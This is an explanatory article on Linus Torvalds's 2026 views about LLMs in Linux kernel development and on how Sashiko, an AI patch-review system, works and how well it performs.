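# Linus Torvalds on AI in Linux kernel development: review, code and human experts

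## What Torvalds said in Mumbai, and how Linux kernel changes are made

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux in 1991 and still makes the final decision on what goes into it, spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) at the Open Source Summit India in Mumbai on 16 June 2026. He talked mainly about the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers and on every Android phone. A kernel is the core of an operating system and manages memory, processes, files and hardware for all the other programs. By AI he meant large language models (LLMs), which read and write text and code. His view was roughly that LLMs find real bugs in the kernel, some of them old and embarrassing, and that competent people still need to correct the bug reports and fixes LLMs produce.

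The session was a conversation because Torvalds dislikes giving talks. Open Source Summit India's schedule entry, *Keynote Linus Torvalds Creator of Linux Git in Conversation with Dirk Hohndel* (2026), lists 35 minutes on the Tuesday morning with Hohndel, a consultant and former chief open source officer at the software company VMware. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*, counted their 30th such appearance on 20 May, at the summit's North American edition. The organiser, the Linux Foundation, describes the Mumbai event in *Open Source Summit India* (2026) as one for open source developers, technologists and community leaders.

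Press reports appeared on 12 and 13 July, almost four weeks after the talk, which is probably why It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It* places the talk itself in July. The quotations come from the technology news site ZDNet. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on AI, Junk Patches, Humans, and Godzilla* (2026) reproduces them at length, and iGuRu.gr's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) translates many of them into Greek. Vaghela, who attended the session, wrote an independent account in *I Went to Open Source Summit India* (2026). He paraphrases more than he quotes, so his wording deserves less weight, but his notes agree with ZDNet's quotations on the main points.

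Much of what Torvalds said makes sense only to someone who knows how a change gets into the kernel and how little of that work he does himself.

### From patch to release

A change to the kernel starts as a patch, which lists the lines to remove and add, with a message explaining the reason. If the work needs several steps, the author sends a patch series. The message ends with some standard lines. In the Signed-off-by line, a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. A bug fix usually has a Fixes: tag, which identifies the earlier change that introduced the bug. A newer line, Assisted-by, is for disclosing which AI tool was used to help produce the patch.

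The author then emails the patch to a public mailing list. The main one is the Linux kernel mailing list (LKML), but most of the kernel's many subsystems, such as memory management, networking or a particular filesystem, have their own. Each subsystem also has one or more maintainers, the developers who decide which patches enter that part of the kernel and pass them on towards Torvalds. Anyone may reply on the list. Reviewers quote the lines they object to and write their comments underneath, and the author revises and reposts the patch, sometimes several times.

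A small patch from December 2025 went through all of these stages. On 14 December the kernel developer Sasha Levin proposed adding 33 lines to a single file, *README*, as guidance for AI coding tools and the people who use them. The revised patch nine days later, Levin (2025), put the detailed guidance in a separate document and had the README file point to it. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, added his Signed-off-by line below Levin's. Maintainers do this when they accept a patch, so that anyone can later see who handled it. The document then went to Torvalds and came out with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported. The patch changed no program code, so there was no risk of it crashing a machine. A fix to a driver or a filesystem takes the same route, but with much more testing and argument.

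Accepted patches go through one more stage before they reach Torvalds. Maintainers keep them in repositories managed with Git, the version-control program that Torvalds also wrote, where each patch becomes a commit, a permanent entry in the history of the code. A repository named linux-next combines many of these repositories every day, so that conflicts between them show up before they reach the official kernel. At the December 2025 Maintainers Summit in Tokyo, a yearly meeting of a small group of kernel maintainers, Torvalds complained that some of the repositories feeding linux-next clearly get no testing, and that finished fixes sometimes sit there without anyone forwarding them to him. *Leading items* (2025), the kernel news site LWN's report of the meeting, also reports that the filesystem developer Ted Ts'o finds linux-next as a whole too flaky to test on.

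Linux kernel releases come every nine or ten weeks. The cycle opens with the merge window, about two weeks in which Torvalds takes in new work that the maintainers consider ready. A maintainer sends him a pull request, an email asking him to take a batch of commits from a given repository. At the Open Source Summit Japan, held in Tokyo the same month, Torvalds said he merges around 12,000 commits from about 200 pull requests in a typical window, according to LWN editor Corbet (2025), in *Episode 29 of the Dirk and Linus show*. He tries to do most of the merging in the first week and keeps the second for merges that need a closer look. After the window closes, developers spend about seven weeks fixing problems, with a test version, or release candidate, every week, starting with rc1. New features that missed the window wait for the next one, which is never more than a few weeks off. Torvalds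 thinks this takes a lot of the stress out of the process.

The kernel project's "no regressions" policy applies throughout the cycle. A change must not break something that worked before, even if it fixes another bug. That is a high standard for any fix, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Torvalds told Hohndel that the rule is technically hard to follow because people sometimes discover a regression long after the change that caused it, when other programs have come to depend on the new behaviour.

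### A maintainer who seldom writes code

Nobody reads all 800 commits a day, and Torvalds doesn't claim to. He looks hardest at the code when two changes conflict, because he has to understand both to combine them correctly, and he finds something badly wrong this way in every merge window. He asks maintainers to leave such conflicts to him because, as he said in Tokyo, he knows merging better than they do, even though they know their subsystems better. He also builds and runs the new kernels on his own machines and finds bugs in every cycle, which annoys him because he does nothing unusual with them.

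Torvalds mostly no longer writes code. In a 2019 conversation with Hohndel in Lyon, excerpted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he said that he was no longer a programmer and that most of the code he wrote was in his emails. When somebody sends a patch, he replies with pseudocode, partly in English, sketching how it ought to work. He told the Tokyo audience in 2025 that he doesn't do coding anymore. In Mumbai he said that Git and email were really the only tools he used, while other maintainers used many more, and a lot of them were starting to use AI to check patches. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I work with people, not tools."

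Changes reach Torvalds last, after other maintainers have handled them, and this affects how far one should trust his judgement of AI. He sees what two hundred pull requests contain and hears what exasperates the people who send them, so he is a good witness to the burden that bad reports and bad patches put on the project. But in June 2026, many of the maintainers below him had more first-hand experience of how well a particular model repairs a particular driver.

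### His claims about AI

In Mumbai, Torvalds withdrew his earlier claim that LLMs might make programmers ten times as productive, saying the figure was "not scientific" and that he had pulled it out of his ass. He had made the claim in Tokyo while talking about compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. He said compilers had sped up development by "1000x" and machine learning might add another 10x, which he gave as a reason to see it as another tool rather than a revolution. Neither figure was based on measurement. In Mumbai he made the much smaller claim that AI had reached the point where "hopefully it creates more productivity than it takes away."

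Torvalds said that until early 2026 the kernel project had seen "more junk being generated by LLMs than we saw useful code". He gave no count, and the remark is hard to reconcile with what he told the other maintainers at a meeting in December, that LLMs had so far written little code for the kernel and that any problems with such code were purely hypothetical. The junk may have arrived in the weeks after that meeting, but it seems likelier that he was using "junk" loosely, for all the LLM output the project had received, since his next sentences were about bug reports.

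He sees those reports as the largest burden. An LLM can describe a bug that doesn't exist, and people then spend a lot of effort finding out that the report was untrue, which he called "a huge drain on resources". Such a report, known as a false positive, is hard to dismiss in the kernel because it looks like a true one. Suppose a report claims that one part of a driver frees memory while another part is still using it. The report names real functions and describes a plausible order of events. To refute it, the maintainer has to follow every path by which the two parts could run at the same time and check which locks they hold. It's FOSS, in its summary of the talk, puts this work at hours, though running the LLM may have taken only a minute.

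Torvalds wants reporters to do more of the work. He said it isn't enough to have an LLM write a bug report and "throw it over the fence to us". He asked for a suggested patch and a person who stays in the discussion to answer questions. Requiring a patch makes it harder to report a bug without first locating it in the code, and it gives the maintainer something to test. The maintainer can also ask the reporter how the failure appeared, or whether the proposed fix was ever run. As Vaghela remembered it, Torvalds said the good reports came from people who had reviewed and cleaned up the LLM's output before approaching a maintainer, and that somebody had to take responsibility for the result by putting their name to it. The kernel project has since turned these demands into written rules for AI-assisted bug reports.

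Vaghela writes that Torvalds mentioned AI-assisted coding had led to many last-minute merge requests, which he had held over for the next release. ZDNet's quotations don't include this detail. Vaghela links it to hallucinated bug reports, which doesn't quite follow, because late merge requests and false reports are different problems. A simpler explanation is that Torvalds was applying his usual practice for late code, with no special penalty for AI. Late pull requests were already his pet peeve in Tokyo, where he said he sometimes makes them wait a cycle, and he was speaking there of human developers who ought to know better. If AI helps people finish more code in the last days before a deadline, more of it will be held over under the same practice.

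His technical complaint was that many of the patches AI produces are "mindless band-aid kind of patches". Such a patch can cure the symptom but leave the same sort of mistake in the code, "waiting in the hallway to hit you in another place". For example, a function might crash when it receives an empty pointer, a memory address that leads nowhere. The quickest patch checks for the empty pointer and returns early, which stops the crash. But the pointer should never have been empty at that stage, and the mistake that made it empty is still there and will turn up in some other function that has no check. A good fix corrects the value where it first went wrong, and may well change how several functions share it. That requires knowing why the subsystem's developers built it as they did, and much of this knowledge is in its maintainers' heads and in old mailing-list threads.

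People also write band-aid patches, and Torvalds did not compare how often people and AI do so. AI presumably makes shallow patches more numerous and more polished, so a patch that would once have shown other signs of inexperience may now come with a fluent explanation.

He uses LLMs himself to write prototypes for his toy projects, which are hobby programs outside the kernel. He said the code is often unusable in that form, but that this is a great way to try something out. He also uses AI to add Godzilla to the holiday pictures he sends his children. For kernel-level fixes, he said, "LLMs, in my experience, have not been at that level yet."

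This has aged worse than anything else he said in Mumbai. By October 2026 Torvalds had a kernel branch of his own with credits to the AI coding tool Claude Code. *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI* (Rudra, 2026) describes the branch as a series of eight patches that cut the extra work the kernel does when many threads, or parallel strands of a program, read the same file. Torvalds had qualified his June statement with "in my experience" and "yet", and both qualifications turned out to matter.

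Torvalds was warmer about AI's bug-finding, though he called some of the problems it had turned up "interesting in a painful kind of way", especially the security holes that appear in the technology press two days later. "I'm very much not a shoot-the-messenger kind of person," he said, and he thought the kernel much better off with LLMs finding bugs, including ones its developers should probably have found two decades ago. This reasoning is sound, because a hole that has been in the code for twenty years is there whether or not anyone publishes it, and an attacker with the same LLM could find it too. But two days is very little time to write a fix that is better than a band-aid and get it to users.

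### Logic errors, Rust and tools for checking C

Torvalds also discussed topics other than AI. He called Linux 7.1 a "steady" improvement and announced that 7.2 would drop support for some very old processors, according to a summary of ZDNet's other report from the session, *'I'm not a programmer' anymore* (2026). He then answered a question about Rust with what may be his clearest remarks in Mumbai on why the kernel needs better checking.

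Most of the kernel is written in C, a language from the early 1970s that gives the programmer direct control of memory and very little protection from memory mistakes. Rust is a newer language whose compiler rejects many programs that might misuse memory, and the kernel now includes some Rust code. Torvalds finds Rust very interesting and C much simpler. According to Vaghela, he compared C to a chainsaw and Rust to a computer-controlled milling machine, and said he preferred the chainsaw. He argued that Rust fixes a few easy bugs but does not fix logic errors, in which the code does exactly what the programmer wrote but the programmer wrote the wrong thing, such as a reversed condition, a misplaced permission check or a missing step. "It does not think for you," he said of Rust. He added that some of the kernel's more prominent recent bugs had been logic errors, and blamed bad programming,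 which happens even in carefully maintained subsystems.

He also objected that Rust's guarantees hold only inside the Rust parts of a program, and most Rust code in Linux interacts with core kernel code in C. He said "all bets are off" there, though he thinks the core C code is of much better quality because it has run in every environment there is.

The speaker at a separate Mumbai session on Rust in the kernel saw the balance differently. Vaghela heard the speaker estimate that Rust would eliminate 80% of the kernel's CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. This estimate and Torvalds's statement can both be true, because the 80% is a share of all CVEs, most of which nobody outside the field hears about, while Torvalds was talking about the few that make the news. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Torvalds undersold Rust by describing these flaws as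 "a few easy bugs".

He said he was more excited by "all the tools we have for verification of C". He mentioned automated tools that verify patches and tools that check patches as they arrive by email, and named Sashiko, an open-source system that uses LLMs to review kernel patches and report suspected bugs. A C or Rust compiler can enforce only rules that somebody has stated formally, so it cannot detect that a test should have been the other way round. A reviewer can notice that the patch does not do what its explanation describes, and an LLM can attempt the same comparison.

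A case from the Maintainers Summit closely matches this. Jens Axboe, a kernel maintainer, gave three human reviewers an old five-line patch with a known bug. None of them found the bug, but an AI tool did. It was a reversed condition in a test, a logic error that Rust would not have caught. One five-line patch is weak evidence, and Axboe may have remembered it because it was striking, though he said the AI always catches that sort of bug and that his other tests on old patches had gone well.

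### Where "better for review than for writing code" comes from

Many readers learned of the Mumbai talk through a summary by Developpez, a French site for software developers. The introduction to its article, *Linus Torvalds s'exprime sur la plus-value de l'IA dans le noyau Linux*, says that Torvalds considers AI a better tool for reviewing code than for generating it, and that human developers have to correct its output in both uses. The headline quotes him as saying yes to AI, but with human expertise required to correct the patches and bug reports it generates. That quotation condenses several answers, and nothing like it appears among the remarks that ZDNet quoted or Vaghela noted down.

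The headline is a fair summary, but it blurs three uses of LLMs: finding bugs in code that has been in the kernel for years, reviewing new patches before a maintainer accepts them, and writing patches. In Mumbai, Torvalds spoke at length about using LLMs to find old bugs, which he approved of, and to write patches, which he mostly didn't. He mentioned patch review while comparing Rust with the checking tools for C, and didn't contrast it with code generation. The headline also drops the word "yet", so a reader could easily mistake his description of the first half of 2026 for a view about what LLMs are inherently good and bad at.

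Developpez correctly calls the talk a restatement of earlier positions. Torvalds's preference for review goes back at least to Tokyo, where he stated it twice in the same month and more directly than in Mumbai.

The first occasion was his public conversation with Hohndel at the Open Source Summit Japan. Corbet reports that Torvalds said he hates the hype around LLMs but believes in the tools. He was not all that interested in using them to write kernel code at that point, and was more interested in using them for maintenance. He said several companies had projects that used LLMs to check patches for problems, and that some of these projects were promising. He hoped such tools would become an important part of kernel development in the coming years.

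Torvalds was more emphatic among his colleagues at the Maintainers Summit on 10 December. During a discussion of what place LLMs should have in kernel work, after some talk of copyright and ethics, he interrupted to say that the conversation was too much about writing code. People were already using LLMs to review patches, to pick out bugs that might deserve a CVE entry, and to identify fixes that should also go into older, still-supported kernel versions. He then brought up an example from Andrew Morton, one of the most senior maintainers, in which an LLM had reviewed a patch that Torvalds had also criticised. The LLM found every fault that Torvalds had found and a few more, and he called the result "stunning".

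Alexei Starovoitov, who was also in the room, gave some figures. His subsystem, BPF, lets the kernel safely run small programs that users supply. He said that automated tools within Meta were producing good reviews about 60% of the time, and reviews with some good points another 20%. Fewer than 20% of the comments were false positives. These figures are useful, but they cover only what the tools produced. They don't include a detection rate, the share of known bugs that a reviewer or tool finds, so they can't show how many bugs the tools missed. Most of the people quoting the results had also already decided to use the tools.

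Developers have complained for years that the kernel has too few reviewers, and Torvalds said LLMs might just solve that problem. A tool can help with the shortage without being as good a reviewer as Torvalds or Morton, because many patches would otherwise get a hurried reading or none.

LWN's reporter at the meeting pointed out that twenty years earlier the kernel project had abruptly lost access to BitKeeper, the proprietary program it used to manage its code. The reporter argued that LLM companies would eventually have to charge far more, and that the project would suffer if it had come to depend on them. Torvalds dismissed this as a "non-argument". He said the kernel project did not have these tools today, so losing them tomorrow would put it back where it was, and in the meantime it should profit from the industry's willingness to waste billions of dollars on getting people to use them.

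Torvalds's answer works only if the human reviewers are still there, and still in practice, when the tools disappear. Soon after he gave it, Starovoitov gave the meeting some reason to doubt that they would be. A fault at the code-hosting site GitHub had recently cut off his subsystem's AI reviews for three days. He said it "felt devastating", and that he waited for the service to return because it reviews better than he does.

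Torvalds did not expect the division of labour to last. He told the maintainers that LLMs were not yet writing kernel code but probably would at some point, and that the project would then really need automated systems to review it all.

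## Sashiko, the AI system that reviews kernel patches

Google engineer Roman Gushchin announced Sashiko on LKML on 17 March 2026, three months after Torvalds told the maintainers that they would need automated review. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) presented several months of work by Gushchin and his colleagues. "Agentic" means that the LLM works in many steps and chooses which parts of the code to read next, instead of answering one question about one text. Sashiko, which is the tool Torvalds mentioned in Mumbai, is named after a Japanese style of stitching that reinforces worn cloth.

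Google gave the code to the Linux Foundation but still pays for the computing. The public service reviews everything sent to LKML, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*, and Gushchin listed several other kernel mailing lists that it covers. Mitchell (2026), in *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel*, cites Google's count of more than 85,000 accepted changes a year, in a code base of over 35 million lines.

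Google's stated reason for building Sashiko is close to what Torvalds said at the Maintainers Summit. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) argues that code review has always limited the speed of large open-source projects, so AI that writes better code doesn't speed them up on its own. Gushchin's team nevertheless wrote most of Sashiko with Gemini CLI, Google's AI coding tool, though a fault in Sashiko produces a bad email rather than a crashed server.

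### The prompts that came first

Sashiko builds on a set of prompts that Chris Mason, a kernel developer at Meta, started writing for Anthropic's Claude in 2025. *Re: Follow-up on Linux-kernel code accessibility* (2026) includes a December 2025 exchange in which Ted Ts'o praised the prompts for recording invariants missing from the kernel's documentation. An invariant is a rule that must always be true, for example that code may change a certain list only while holding a certain lock. Ts'o added that the prompts also worked with Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3.

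Julia Lawall, another participant, had just wished for a machine-checkable way to write down the invariants that developers keep in their heads. Mason's prompts are not machine-checkable, and an LLM, which reads them much as a newcomer reads a colleague's notes, can misapply them. But they do record some of this knowledge, and the lack of it leads to band-aid patches.

Mason improved the prompts by hand. Gushchin (2026) told the memory-management maintainer Lorenzo Stoakes in *Re: Introduce Sashiko* that, for the BPF subsystem, Mason went through developers' replies to the AI's comments and adjusted the instructions. Suppose the LLM flags a function for changing a list without taking the lock, and a developer replies that every caller already holds it. The reply doesn't change the LLM, but Mason can add a line to the BPF prompt to prevent the same comment in later reviews.

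Gushchin wrote that somebody now had to repeat this for all the other subsystems. In March, only some of them had good prompts. He wanted a short list of the high-level concepts that are hard to grasp from the code, rather than long documentation, which he thought might even do harm. So the quality of an AI review depends partly on whether someone who knows the subsystem has written that list.

Developers were getting AI reviews by email before Sashiko existed. The figures Alexei Starovoitov gave at the Maintainers Summit came from automated tools at Meta. NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews Locally* describes how the networking list, BPF and some other subsystems use Mason's prompts. Anyone can download the prompts and ask an LLM to apply them to a patch. Sashiko added coverage of all of LKML and a longer review procedure.

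### How Sashiko collects a patch and its context

Sashiko monitors the public archive of the kernel mailing lists and picks up new patches as they arrive. According to the project's README, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, it can also take patches from the code-hosting sites GitHub and GitLab, or from a developer's own computer. Local reviews let authors find mistakes before they share a patch with other developers. For these reviews, Sashiko applies the patch to a temporary copy of the source and sends no email.

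A patch shows only the changed lines and a few lines around them, which is often too little to judge it. Suppose a patch changes a function so that it can now return a null pointer. The new code may be fine, but a caller in another file may use the result without checking it. To catch this bug, the reviewer has to find every caller.

Sashiko therefore gives the LLM more than the patch. It can send related commits, whole files and other material from the kernel's history, and the LLM can search the code for more context. Sashiko also adds general prompts and prompts for the relevant subsystem. All of this goes to the company that runs the LLM. That hardly matters for patches on a public list, but the README warns people reviewing unpublished code to make sure they are allowed to share it.

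### The eleven stages

Version 0.2.5 of Sashiko reviews each patch in eleven stages. Each of the first seven looks for a different kind of problem. Gushchin wrote that this roughly imitates human review and forces the LLM to look at the change from different angles.

1. The LLM works out the main goal of the patch and looks for flaws in the basic idea, including changes that would break the interface between the kernel and ordinary programs.
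2. It compares the code with the author's explanation, looking for missing pieces and for side effects that the explanation leaves out.
3. It traces the order in which the code runs, looking for logic errors, unhandled failures and loops that run once too often. The reversed condition in Jens Axboe's five-line patch would belong here.
4. It checks memory and other resources. Code may forget to free memory, free it twice, or go on using it after freeing it.
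5. It checks locking, since two threads may change the same data at once, or each wait forever for a lock that the other holds.
6. It looks for security holes, such as writing past the end of a buffer or copying leftover memory contents to a user's program.
7. It reviews drivers as a hardware engineer would, checking how the code accesses the device's registers and whether its memory operations happen in the right order.

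The seven search stages will report some problems that don't exist, so the remaining four stages sort through the results. In an invented example, a patch adds a second receive queue to a network driver. In stage 4, the LLM reports that the driver can free the queue's buffer while the interrupt handler, the code that runs when a packet arrives, is still using it. In stage 5, it reports the same issue as a locking problem. Stage 8 merges the two reports.

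Sashiko also keeps a record of the concerns that the LLM considered and dismissed. In the example, the LLM may have dismissed this problem in another stage because the driver switches off the interrupt before freeing the buffer. Stage 9 compares the concern with the dismissal and checks the code to see which is right. The driver does switch off the interrupt first in normal operation, but if setting up the queue fails halfway, it jumps straight to the line that frees the buffer, so Stage 9 keeps the concern.

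In stage 10 the LLM checks the remaining concerns again, filters out false positives and estimates whether each problem is critical, high, medium or low severity. In stage 11 it writes a polite email with its comments under the quoted lines, as a human reviewer would. Mitchell also describes separating the step of finding possible defects from the step of verifying them. This should help, but an LLM also does the verifying, and if it misunderstands a locking rule in stage 5, it may well misunderstand it the same way in stage 10. The README gives no figures for how many true or false concerns each stage removes.

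At launch, developers could read Sashiko's reviews only on a website, but Konstantin Ryabitsev was already adding them to b4, a program many maintainers use to fetch patches from the mailing lists. Gushchin promised that Sashiko would send emails only for subsystems that opted in. Each subsystem could choose whether the reviews went to the patch author alone, to the maintainers as well, or to everybody on the list. The ext4 filesystem developers first had reviews sent only to the patch author and the maintainer. They then found the false positive rate low enough and asked for the reviews to go to their mailing list too, according to *Re: Stop false review statements*.

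### What a review costs and what comes of it

Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduces a status line from a Sashiko review in March 2026. Sashiko had reviewed the first patch of a series and found one high-severity problem and no others. The LLM's input for this review was 1,795,946 tokens, about 700 times its output of 2,506. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Much of the input was probably the same code, sent again at each stage.

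If reviewing each of the 85,000 changes accepted in a year took as many tokens as that one review did, the total would be about 150 billion. The real number of reviews is higher, because authors revise and repost patches and maintainers reject some of them. An estimate based on one review is poor, but it shows why it matters that Google pays.

Stoakes, who maintains one of the most delicate parts of the kernel, first encountered Sashiko in the week of its launch, when he looked up one of his own patch series on the website. Sashiko had reported bugs in it. He readily accepted the findings as real and told Gushchin that he was going to fix some of them. In the same message he asked Gushchin not to send such reviews to the memory-management list yet, because the false positive rate had to come down "a fair bit" first. The maintainers' later dispute over Sashiko starts from much the same two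 observations, that it finds real bugs and that it reports too many false ones.

### The launch test

The only measurement in Gushchin's announcement was that Sashiko, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had found 53% of a set of 1,000 recent bugs. A couple of months earlier, the figure had been in the low 30s. He credited the rise to better models and to improvements in the procedure and the subsystem prompts, but didn't say how much each had contributed.

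The test relies on the Fixes: tag in a bug fix, which identifies the commit that introduced the bug. One can take a recent fix, have Sashiko review the faulty commit as if it were new, and see whether the review mentions the bug. Gushchin left the 1,000 bugs unfiltered rather than selecting ones that an LLM would find easy. They included build failures and performance problems that he considered very hard or impossible to spot by reading the code, so he doubted that any reviewer could reach 100%.

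With a sample of this size, chance alone would move the result by two or three percentage points in either direction. The README's figure of 53.6% is therefore effectively the same result, but the rise from the low 30s is far too large to be due to chance.

Gushchin stressed, correctly, that human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, which makes 53% impressive as a measure of what Sashiko could add to the existing process. If it had reviewed those 1,000 commits before the maintainers accepted them, it would have warned their authors about more than 500 bugs that went into the kernel.

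The README goes further and says that this is "in some sense" already above the human level. The test can't support that, because it includes only bugs that human reviewers missed, so people necessarily scored zero. A bug caught on the mailing list never reaches the kernel or gets a Fixes: tag, so it can't be among the 1,000. Sashiko would also score zero on a test built only from bugs that people caught and it missed. A fair comparison would need patches as they were first posted, with all the bugs that people or tools later found in them.

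Even that would leave out the bugs that nobody has found yet. Torvalds said in Mumbai that LLMs were turning up bugs the developers should have found two decades ago, so there are evidently many of these. Bugs with recent Fixes: tags may be easier to notice than undiscovered ones, since somebody noticed them. Sashiko's detection rate for undiscovered bugs could be lower, or higher if LLMs are good at finding the kinds of bug that people overlook.

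The LLM may also have had access to the answers. Sashiko lets it search the kernel's history. If the copy used in the test ran up to the present, a search for the name of a faulty function could bring up the later fix, with a `Fixes:` tag pointing to the commit under review. The LLM might also have seen the fix in its training data. Neither the announcement nor the README says whether the test hid later fixes. Using recent bugs makes it less likely that the fixes were in the training data, and using a copy of the kernel that stops at the faulty commit would keep them out of the search results. Gushchin's team may well have taken this obvious second precaution, but if they didn't, the 53% figure is too high.

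The figure is also for an older LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The README for version 0.2.5 still reports that model's result, and in a May 2026 message quoted by Greg KH (2026) in *Re: Stop false review statements*, Gushchin said the public service was still using the model. If the earlier rise is any guide, a newer LLM with the same prompts would probably find more.

### Why the detection rate isn't enough

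Maintainers want to know how likely a review's comments are to be right. The detection rate doesn't measure this, because it counts only the real bugs that the tool finds, not its other reports. A tool that flagged every line of every patch would be useless, even though it would find nearly all the bugs.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A subsystem receives 1,000 patches, 100 of which contain one bug each. A tool with a detection rate of 53% finds 53 of the bugs. If it also makes 20 false comments, the maintainer gets 73 comments, and 27% of them are wrong. If it makes 200 false comments with the same detection rate, the maintainer gets 253 comments, and 79% of them are wrong.

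The share of comments that are wrong also depends on the quality of the patches. Suppose the quieter tool reviews another 1,000 patches, written so carefully that only 20 contain a bug. It finds about 11 of them and again makes 20 false comments. About 65% of its comments are now wrong, although the tool hasn't changed.

| Invented case, 1,000 patches each | Patches with a bug | Bugs found at 53% | False comments | Share of comments that are wrong |
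|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet tool, ordinary patches | 100 | 53 | 20 | 27% |
| Noisy tool, ordinary patches | 100 | 53 | 200 | 79% |
| Quiet tool, very careful authors | 20 | about 11 | 20 | about 65% |

This may partly explain why experienced maintainers describe Sashiko so differently. In *Stop false review statements*, part of a May 2026 thread, Kozlowski (2026) estimated that roughly 80–90% of its findings were false positives. Guenter Roeck replied that roughly 80–90% of the findings he had seen were true. Both were annoyed, and neither had counted. But they look after different parts of the kernel, so both could be roughly right about the findings they receive.

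Sashiko's measured accuracy also depends on whether one counts reviews or comments. Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko part of the memory-management workflow, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Stoakes objected that this was the share of reviews that identified a real bug, not the share of comments that were right. For example, ten reviews with three comments each would have a hit rate of 60% if six of them identified at least one real bug. If every comment in those six reviews were right, 12 of the 30 comments would be wrong (40%), but if only one comment in each were right, 24 would be wrong (80%).

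### Measuring the false positives

Gushchin said from the start that false positives were much harder to measure. In March, his impression from checking reviews by hand was that Sashiko was "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or raised too many minor issues. The README puts false positives "well within 20% range", based on limited manual checks, and calls most of them a grey zone. A comment can be correct but not worth anyone's time, for example when it warns of a failure that could happen only if the computer ran out of memory during start-up.

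A proper test would need patches known to contain no bugs, so that any bug reported in them would be a false positive. Gushchin asked the kernel developers for a vetted set of "officially perfect commits". Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any, and said that certainly none of his own qualified. Gushchin said the same was true of his, and that this was why the problem was so hard.

Replies on the mailing lists can settle whether a finding is true, but only if someone who knows the code answers. The people with the worst opinion of Sashiko may not reply. Kozlowski wrote in May 2026 that he had completely stopped reading its reviews.

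In March Gushchin suggested to Stoakes that Sashiko could filter its reviews by severity. It could send out only those with critical or high-severity findings, or send every review to the author and copy the maintainers only when something looked serious. That would spare the maintainers the nitpicks but would also hide some real bugs that the LLM had rated too low.

### Comments about somebody else's bug

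Sashiko's correct findings sometimes reach the wrong person, because the LLM also reads the surrounding code and reports old bugs there to whoever has just sent a patch nearby. Brian Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, wondered whether this explained some of the maintainers' frustration. For *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), he downloaded the reviews of all 406 patch series from the memory-management list that Sashiko had on file on 1 April. Of these, 252 contained findings, and he had the full text for 204.

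He sorted 466 findings with a program that looked for phrases such as "this patch adds" or "not introduced by this patch". About 72% were about the submitted patch itself, 12% about how the new code interacted with existing code, and 9% about bugs that predated the patch. The program couldn't classify the rest.

The interaction findings were the longest, averaging 103 words, because the LLM had to describe how the existing code behaves before explaining what the patch would break. Exelbierd suspects these are the hardest findings for a human reviewer to produce. If so, they may be more useful to a maintainer than their 12% share suggests, though he didn't test whether they were correct.

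Four out of five reviews mentioned no old bugs. In the rest, old bugs took up 28% of the text on average, and more than three quarters in a few cases. LWN singled out this uneven spread as his main finding. So most patch authors never notice the problem, while one in five gets a fair amount to read about code they didn't write. The bugs described range from typos in nearby comments to serious memory errors that need fixing.

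Exelbierd had also suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same existing bugs to different authors. He compared reviews within 16 subsystems and found only one pair of nearly identical findings, on two similar patches from the same author. However, he searched for similar wording, so he could have missed a bug that was described in two different ways.

### Where Sashiko is weak

According to Sashiko's README, the system may find a bug in one run, then miss it or find different bugs in the next. If it has a 50% chance of spotting a particular bug, it may miss the bug in the first version of a patch and report it in the second, even though the author hasn't changed those lines. This looks arbitrary to the author, and it means that a review without findings is only weak evidence that a patch is sound. Running every review twice would raise the chance of catching that bug to 75%, but it would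 also double the cost and produce more false comments.

Large patches and long series are harder to review than small ones because an LLM overlooks details more easily when it has more text to keep track of. NIPA AIR recommends Mason's original single prompt for small to medium patches and a newer mode for large ones. Mason (2026), in *[RFC] AI review prompt updates*, introduced that mode in January. It splits a large change into chunks and reviews each separately, which he said often takes fewer tokens. Separate reviews could miss a bug that arises only from the combination of two chunks, for instance when one takes a lock and the other returns without releasing it.

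A misleading explanation can also cause the review to miss a problem. Mason wrote that his prompts have the AI look for bugs in the proposed change, but not judge whether the thesis behind the patch is correct. For example, an author might blame a crash on a null pointer and add a check for it, like the band-aid patches that Torvalds complained about. The check is correct C, does what the explanation says, and introduces no new bug, so a reviewer who accepts the explanation has no reason to object.

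Mason knew this was a problem with fixes for bugs reported by syzkaller, a program that feeds the kernel huge numbers of unusual inputs until something crashes. These reports show that a crash happened, but the author of the fix often has to work out why. At the suggestion of another developer, Johannes Weiner, Mason added an extra step that checks whether the described bug is real whenever the explanation mentions syzkaller. He said it already caught some good issues and would need a lot of fine-tuning. Sashiko's first stage, which looks for flaws in the basic idea of a patch, does some of the same checking for other patches.

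Hardware poses a different difficulty because the necessary information often isn't in the code. A driver may write 0x40 to a register without indicating whether this starts or resets the device. That information is in the manufacturer's manual, and many manuals are confidential. In stage 7 the LLM can detect that the driver uses a different value elsewhere, or that a related device needs a pause after the reset, but it can't determine what the chip does. A human reviewer without the manual has the same problem, but might own the device and be able to test it.

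The other limits are matters of choice. Gushchin told Stoakes that he believed Mason's prompts had at first strongly favoured avoiding false positives, which meant missing real bugs, and that Mason was looking to relax them a little. Gushchin had no hard data on how many bugs had been missed as a result. Reducing one kind of error increases the other, and the best balance depends on the subsystem. Missing a bug matters more in memory management, where it can corrupt data on millions of machines, than in the driver for an old joystick port, where it may affect no one.

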